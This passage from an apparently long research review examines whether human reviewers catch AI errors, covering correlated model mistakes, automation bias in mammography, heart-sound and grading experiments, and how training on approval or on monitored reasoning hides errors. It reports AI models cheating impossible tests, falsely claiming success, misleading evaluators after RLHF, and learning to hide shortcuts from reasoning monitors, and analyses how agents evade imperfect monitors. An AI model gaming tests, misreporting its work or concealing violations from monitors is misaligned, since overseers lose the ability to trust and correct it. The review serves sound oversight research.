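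Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both of their benchmarks, mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

In the same study, nine models marked written answers by 39 others without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

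Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. They counted how often two models that had both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

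Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that developers have since surpassed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on problems that mostly required a worked-out answer. On 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted only about 2%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

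Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. This matters for the reply about diversity because reviewers may look reasonably different when compared in pairs, yet all get some of the same cases wrong. No method of choosing among the 67 models' answers could have solved those 17 problems.

A group can fail even when almost every error is visible to at least one member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of them was right. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

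Using different companies' models may not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

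### When raters saw the AI's suggestions

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance helped people catch more of the errors. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, a method adapted from work by Xu and colleagues.

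Overall accuracy barely moved. Committees went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. On the errors of the model that assisted them, however, they did much worse:

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Right on Sonnet's errors (candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right on Gemini's errors (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

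A rise in accuracy of 7.3 and 11.5 points on items that the models had got right hid the loss. With the candidate answers, the share of all items that both the committee and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to almost 28%. Even on unsafe robot plans, where people had been most accurate, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

Showing raters alternative answers did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer about the user's risk of an eating disorder that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw the candidate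 answers did not, after reading a rationale for calling the second statement truthful.

Raters often had little to do on the smaller questions. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already answered 96% of them, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. All the unassisted ratings of robot tasks came from only 11 people, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions. Differences between the people could therefore account for part of the decline. Still, the decline was large for both kinds of assistance and occurred specifically on the models' errors, as one would expect if the raters were following the models.

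### Knowing when to trust the person

Replacing Sonnet's verdicts with the unassisted committee's would have corrected 12.7% of the items and introduced errors in 15.5%, making the results slightly worse overall. To gain from the differences between people and AI, an organisation has to know which to believe when they disagree. Always choosing the correct verdict when either was right would have given 78.0% accuracy, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone.

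Shi and colleagues tried 260 routing configurations, which combined different datasets, confidence measures, ways of adjusting those measures, and human-model pairings. The rules chose between the human and model answers mostly by comparing confidence. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Across all test items together, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted committees gained about one of the twelve available points.

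The models' confidence was a poor guide to when a human answer should replace the AI's, because the models were often sure of their mistakes. Each model answered every item five times, and its consistency was used as one sign of confidence. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that a committee got right, so a rule based on consistency kept the wrong answers. For Gemini, one fitted rule always chose the AI's answer and missed all 418 corrections that people could have supplied.

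Missed corrections were concentrated in the tasks closest to safety work. A rule based on consistency and two based on the content of the question all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections in the robot, deception and suspicious-agent datasets. In the other five datasets, all three missed the same 3% or 4%. A similar problem could arise at companies that use automated monitors to choose the few transcripts a person reads, because someone able to recognise an error may never be shown it.

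### Errors that the benchmarks cannot count

These figures come from tasks chosen because they are hard for both people and AI. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and looked for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%. They excluded a test of finding backdoors in code, for example, because the model was right 95.8% of the time. This selection makes sense for studying how people and AI could help each other, but the argument about advanced AI concerns the few errors left in a system that is almost always right. The study provides little evidence about whether people would notice those errors.

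Mistakes in the answer key can also raise or lower the measured overlap. If the key is wrong and both the person and the AI are right, the item counts as a shared error. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. They describe one transcript in which assisted raters seemed to have trusted the AI's verdict of "suspicious" too readily, but a closer reading showed that the agent had leaked data.

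*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such near-unanimity is rare, and faulty answer keys do not explain most shared errors. When *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* removed the 5.5% of its questions with suspect answers, the average shared error changed by only about 5%.

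The opposite mistake is more serious for the argument about human review. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors, and the people who write the answer key overlook 10 of them. A reviewer catches 15 of the other 30 and none of those 10. The measured catch rate is 50%, but the true rate is 37.5%. If the reviewer did notice one of the 10, the benchmark would record a false alarm. Reviewers are likely to miss the same errors that key-writers miss, so a key based on human judgement tends to understate how far reviewers' mistakes overlap with the AI's.

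Some benchmarks, including Kohli's main tests of AI judges, treat the annotators' majority view as the correct answer, so they cannot detect a mistake that most annotators make.

Researchers can avoid the problem by building cases whose answers they know in advance. For example, they can give an AI agent a hidden harmful task and record whether it succeeds. The answer key can then include errors that reviewers miss. But someone has to think of each error first, so these tests share the weakness of planted flaws. An AI could make mistakes that nobody had imagined and nobody could see without changing its scores on any of these benchmarks.

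## Experiments in which people check faulty machine output

In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who had an AI's help caught fewer of its errors than raters working alone, but differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Experiments can test the machine's influence more directly by giving the same cases to people who see its output and to people who do not.

### Mammograms with and without prompts

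Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used this design with film readers at British breast-screening centres. The program was the kind Strigini and colleagues had modelled. It marks suspicious areas of a mammogram with prompts, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

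Twenty readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms with prompts from a computer detection program. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the program failed on 20 of these, marking only the wrong areas in 11 and nothing in nine. The readers recalled 52% of the patients with cancer, compared with 76% in an earlier trial of the same program. The researchers could not tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they showed the same films to 19 other readers without prompts.

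| Share of correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only the wrong areas marked (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, something marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, nothing marked (18) | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers then reviewed the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without prompts.

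Readers who never saw the program's prompts recalled 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly, but only 54% of the visible cancers it had left unmarked. The program could not have influenced these readers, so the unmarked cancers must have been hard for people as well as for the program. Seeing the program's output lowered the rate further, from 54% to 33%. Removing that influence would therefore still leave almost half of these cancers undetected.

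The size of the influence is less certain than its existence. The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with prompts also recalled 81% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 90% for readers without prompts. That difference could be chance, but if the group with prompts was generally less inclined to recall patients, the loss specific to unmarked cancers is nearer 12 points than 21. Lower skill is an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, the most qualified readers, compared with six of the 19 without.

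The mix of cases was also artificial. Half the patients had cancer, far more than in real screening, and the program missed two-thirds of the cancers. All 20 readers had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30%, and nobody warned them it would do worse this time. Both groups saw the same films, so the mix cannot explain the difference between them, but readers with less reason to trust the program might have relied on it less. Some seem not to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful.

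### How a missing prompt misleads

Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they point out that taking reassurance from a missing prompt can be quite rational. Readers with prompts did better on healthy patients whose films had no marks, scoring 94% against 88% for readers without prompts. The habit that spared these patients unnecessary tests may also have led readers to miss the unmarked cancers.

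Rules may not be enough to prevent this. The screening procedure said that a reader who had decided to recall a patient before seeing the prompts must not reverse that decision afterwards. But Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) observe in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that a reader can follow this rule and still leave a doubtful case undecided until the prompts appear. The problem can also arise without complacency. A reader who distrusts the program still has to work out why each false prompt is there, and may then have less time and attention for the rest of the film.

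The earlier trial helps address the lack of random assignment, because its 50 readers read all 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order. On average, the prompts made no significant difference. But Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found opposite effects within that average. With prompts, the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 most difficult cancers, while the other 44 readers recalled 1.6 points more of the 45 easier ones. The researchers chose these groupings after looking at the data, and six readers is a small group, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction makes sense, though, because the best readers are the most likely to find difficult cancers unaided, so their detection rate has the furthest to fall.

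Seeing a machine's output can also lead people to share its blind spots, even on cases they would otherwise find easy. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy, a difference that ought to make human review valuable. But when the nurses saw the most misleading predictions, their ability to tell emergencies from other cases dropped by 96% to 120%. A drop of more than 100% means that, on those cases, they were more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

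### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when an AI that has been reliable starts to fail. The participants were 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, which they understood to have been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the advice by hand so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth.

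The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, 58% is also the share of its errors they caught there. Random guessing would have produced 50% accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice and then let them change their answer, expecting this to protect them from the AI's errors. These physicians caught 52% of the errors in the last block, while those who saw the advice first caught 65%. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the standard error of that difference is about seven points. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and it gives no sign that judging first helped.

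The physicians who judged first also provide the clearest evidence of influence, because their answers before and after seeing the advice can be compared. Their initial accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so the later recordings were not noticeably harder. In the last block their final answers were worse than their initial ones, so they gave up correct judgements after seeing incorrect advice. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, although those answers were as good as before, so they seem to have blamed the disagreements partly on themselves.

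Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. In the last block, the researchers had even paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch may itself have affected the physicians' answers, which complicates the result. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part. Real systems rarely collapse this fast.

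### Counting the same evidence twice

A machine can mislead people even when they give it too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

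To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

**log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)**

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the abnormality is present to the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how far the AI's estimate favours one possibility over the other. An ideal reader would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only what the AI's estimate adds to their own reading of the X-ray. The version that best fitted the radiologists had *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88 and treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

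In an invented example, one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI, responding only to the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Its estimate contains no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, and a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 72%. Even a radiologist who gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of its full weight will raise it to 48%.

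*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this mistake as treating agreement between sources as independent corroboration. It matters for human review because it lets the AI's influence on the reviewer and the difficulties they share reinforce each other. If a misleading shadow inclines both the AI and the reviewer toward the same wrong answer, the AI's agreement will make the reviewer more confident in it.

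Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* when double counting does more harm than good. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the overlap is above one half, making a weak AI more capable can reduce the accuracy of a person who gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap. By their formula, such a person loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. But in that average, gains where the AI is right offset losses where it is wrong, so the catch rate could fall much further.

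Agarwal and colleagues inferred the double counting from a statistical model rather than observing it directly. They used the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answers, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions. The main results held under several other ways of defining the correct answers, but none of these can reveal an abnormality that all the experts missed.

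### Errors in plain sight

A reviewer may leave an error uncorrected even when finding it takes no skill. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the other half that an AI had.

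When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the right grade on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away, an error about 14% larger. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics increased the difference to 0.3 points, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 22% larger error. When the proposed grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

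Every teacher saw a proposed grade, so the experiment cannot show how they would have marked the work without one. Attributing a mistakenly harsh grade to an AI made teachers somewhat less likely to correct it fully. Teachers also made fairly large errors when the proposed grade was attributed to a colleague, which suggests that human advice can mislead too. The experiment recorded teachers' grades but not what they noticed, so some may have seen the discrepancy and deferred anyway.

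Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems competent, but the evidence for this is thin. They asked teachers about competence only after the teachers had given their grades, and on average teachers rated the AI as less competent than the human colleague, whether the grading was strict or lenient.

### Can better procedures remove the influence?

One reply is that a better review procedure could remove the machine's influence on reviewers. The most popular proposal is a blind first reading, in which reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Amoei and colleagues recommend it for doctors, and Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that techniques of this kind can reduce over-reliance on AI. The heart-sound trial is evidence against the proposal. The mammography study is weaker evidence against it, since readers were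 told in training to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, but did not have to write down a decision first.

However, the physicians in the heart-sound trial could revise their first answers after seeing the AI's, and they went wrong when they did. A stricter procedure would keep the first answer on record and refer every disagreement with the AI to someone else. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, every correct first answer would then have been referred. This version of the remedy should protect against the AI's influence almost by definition, provided that the person who settles the disagreement does not simply side with the AI.

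A blind first reading takes a lot of work, because someone has to do the whole task again without help, which removes much of the reason for using AI. Reading a mammogram twice is feasible, but for a large piece of software, a blind first reading would mean designing or writing the program oneself. And when the AI and the reviewer independently make the same mistake, as with many of the unmarked cancers, they don't disagree, so the case isn't referred to anyone else.

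The evidence that training helps is weak so far. Wrong recommendations misled the physicians in the trial cited by Amoei and colleagues despite their training in AI literacy. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had also studied the AI's record, looked at 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. General warnings may be the wrong kind of training. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers need to see exactly how and when their own judgement goes wrong. Her team is developing a course on this but has not yet reported results.

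Planted errors, which Apollo Research proposed for measuring the catch rate, could also supply that kind of lesson. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends the same measurement to any company that relies on human review. The heart-sound trial suggests that meeting more errors will not by itself make reviewers alert, since most of the physicians did not notice when the AI began giving only wrong answers. But they never learned during the trial whether an answer was correct. An organisation that plants an error knows the correct answer and can tell the reviewer straight away. Whether this would make people better at catching *unplanted* errors is an open question, and Neely's article is a consultant's proposal that does not test it.

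Developers could also train AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using, as Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggests in an interview in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). Kong and colleagues recommend the same. This would reduce double counting and might also reduce common difficulty, but reviewers can hardly check evidence that they cannot see or interpret. An AI that detects cancer from patterns invisible to radiologists would complement them very well, but they would have no way to tell which of its detections were wrong.

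Another option is to show the AI's answer less often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of their cases are best assigned to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. This is a sensible way to divide work, but no human reviews the cases assigned to the AI.

### Beyond narrow machines

The machines in these experiments marked areas of an image, gave a probability, or proposed a label or a grade. None of them gave an argument for its answer, as a current language model can. An argument might help the reviewer find a mistake by providing something definite to check, or it might make the mistake more convincing, as the rationale about the chatbot and the user's gender apparently did in the study by Shi and colleagues. Experiments without such arguments cannot settle which effect is more common.

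Like the benchmarks, these experiments cover only errors that someone could identify, whether by biopsy, by expert consensus or because they had written the error themselves.

Most of the tasks were also ones that the reviewers could do reasonably well by themselves, which limits what the results imply about more advanced AI. The AI's influence does harm when it leads reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The less they can judge unaided, the fewer of these mistakes a blind first reading can prevent. A physician can listen to a heart before seeing the AI's output, but the same physician's first opinion of a long proof in algebraic geometry would be of very little use.

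## What training on human approval does to the errors that remain

In the experiments described so far, people's verdicts had no effect on the machine, but developers of language models use such verdicts to train their models, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model over many attempts to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model because paying people to read every attempt would cost too much. The reward model cannot learn from human verdicts to mark down an error that people consistently overlook.

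### One round of approval, and then many

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 80 are sound, 10 have flaws the reviewer can see and 10 have flaws the reviewer can't see. The reviewer rejects the 10 with visible flaws and approves the other 90, which cuts the share of flawed outputs from 20% to 11%. If the same reviewer checks those 90 again, they will catch none of the flaws, down from half the first time, because only the flaws they can't see are left. Anyone who judged quality by the approval rate would see a rise from 90% to 100%.

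Training repeats this step many times, making approved kinds of output more common and discarding the others. If the reviewer approves sound outputs and those with hidden flaws equally often, their ratio stays at 80 to 10 however long training runs. But a small difference in approval rates compounds. Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of outputs with hidden flaws but only 90% of sound ones, perhaps because correct answers are sometimes hedged or disappointing. If each round scales the share of each kind in proportion to its approval rate, 18% of outputs are flawed after 10 rounds and 27% after 20. If the approval rates are swapped, the flawed share falls to 4% after 20 rounds.

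Selecting outputs by human approval removes visible errors, but it makes hidden ones more common only if people prefer the flawed outputs to the sound ones. Whether they do has to be measured for each task and training method. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) criticizes the discussion of which traits training makes more common for relying mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes a way to measure the pressures involved.

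### When AI does the safety research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the selection argument to a plan, proposed by several AI researchers, to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to secretly pursue a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

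The argument begins with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criterion of success, and hard to supervise if human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Human experts get such questions wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, and later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. But a company that wrongly clears a dangerous system might deploy it before anyone finds the error.

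Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why people should find errors harder to spot in AI research than in human research. The support for them varies:

| Reason | Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Follows from the selection argument if people prefer flawed work; the direct experiment is disputed |
| Alien mistakes | Agents err in ways that people would not, so reviewers do not look for them | Mostly prediction |
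| Correlated research | Agents that share weights and training data make the same mistakes | Measured on test questions, not on safety research |
| Volume | Agents produce more evidence than people can check, with more hidden connections | Agents already write faster than people read; the effect on safety assessments is a prediction |
| Arguments people cannot follow | Some solutions may rest on concepts that no human reviewer grasps | Prediction about more capable systems |

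In their example of an alien mistake, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so overlap measurements like those by Shi and colleagues would miss this kind of blind spot.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' published figures as evidence about current systems. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but not that people miss it, since the developers caught every case they counted. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but predict that this will change as agents take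 on work that is harder to verify.

#### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system is safe, all relying on the same theory of how AI systems behave. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is still a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is false, which would make the papers worthless as evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%, some fifty times higher.

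A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still miss this error, because it arises only when someone combines the papers. Comparing them two at a time may not reveal it either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no pair is correlated, much as Chen proved for groups of AI models that fail together.

### The first direct experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a programming task, another small model wrote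 solutions to coding problems, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

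| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed. In programming, the catch rate fell from about 70% to 52%, and in the two reading conditions it fell to 35% and 30%. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions does not explain them. Lack of effort doesn't explain them either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. In the first reading condition, people misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

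Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval signal, rather than further training itself, caused the problem.

#### What a re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious challenge to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They went through its code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored arguments about a passage they never received. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, almost every time.

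A rerun of the Chatbot Arena condition used a newer model, gave both models the full passage, and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original. Another run kept the newer model but cut the passages again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result.

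The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has limits. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the other reading condition, and they examined the programming task only partly. They found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and that a length cap may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions. They question how strong the effect is in the standard method, where paid annotators supply the feedback. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack the full text too.

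The reading experiment is poor evidence about well-run training in which the reward model can check the answer, but better evidence about what happens when the judge cannot see what makes an answer right, which is the situation Bowkis and colleagues fear. Even there the match is imperfect, because a highly capable AI would often have the right answer, whereas the model in this experiment usually had no way to find it and could improve its score only by sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues did not run the version closest to that situation, in which the model would get the whole passage and the judge would get none of it.

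### When a check becomes part of the training

A similar effect can occur when the check is automatic. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of other models, to find out whether a model took an improper shortcut. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

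Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, but Google also examined the solutions and could tell that it was not. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was not part of any released model's training and did not involve human approval, so it supports the selection argument only by analogy.

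OpenAI deliberately tried training on models' written reasoning. Its paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that including a reasoning monitor in the reward made agents more capable and better behaved as long as the training pressure was light. Under enough pressure, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the models learned to hide their intentions. Anthropic has also trained on written reasoning more than once, by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers may therefore overlook misbehaviour or mistake it for an honest error.

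*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given the results above, this decline could reflect either better training or better-hidden cheating. Only a check that played no part in the training can distinguish the two.

#### Why bigger penalties do not help in a blind spot

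Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a general case in which an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule earns one extra point and getting caught loses four. Training then discourages violations that the monitor catches more than a quarter of the time and encourages the rest. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers the threshold to 5%, but no penalty is large enough to discourage a violation that the monitor never catches. Baum adds that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

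Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a less gloomy result. In their economic model, stricter audits leave the remaining violations better hidden. But even rare audits can deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which cases the auditors will pick. A developer can penalize an AI far more severely than a court could punish a person. Where an agent can erase the evidence, developers have to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder.

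If an auditor has the same blind spot as the first reviewer, the audit would not usefully meet the first condition, because the evidence would survive but nobody would recognise it. Both analyses are theoretical, and neither estimates how often real violations go unnoticed.

### Why a student need not copy its teacher's mistakes

A model trained on flawed verdicts may not learn the flaws, although the selection argument assumes it will. A capable model has already learned much from its initial training on text, and human verdicts may only need to indicate which task people want done. If the code a programmer approves usually works but occasionally has a hidden bug, "write working code" is a simpler lesson than "write working code except where this programmer would miss the bug".

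Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by letting a weak AI model stand in for the human. They trained the weak model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the strong student closes:

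**performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)**

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap, while one that only copied its supervisor would recover none.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a roughly GPT-2-level model supervised it. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% of the gap. Larger students also agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did.

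The results were weaker on chess puzzles and reward modelling. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, is the closest of the tasks to training on approval. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on it and almost never more than 20%. Even full recovery would not have removed human blind spots, because the answers counted as correct were themselves human preferences.

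#### Random mistakes and regular ones

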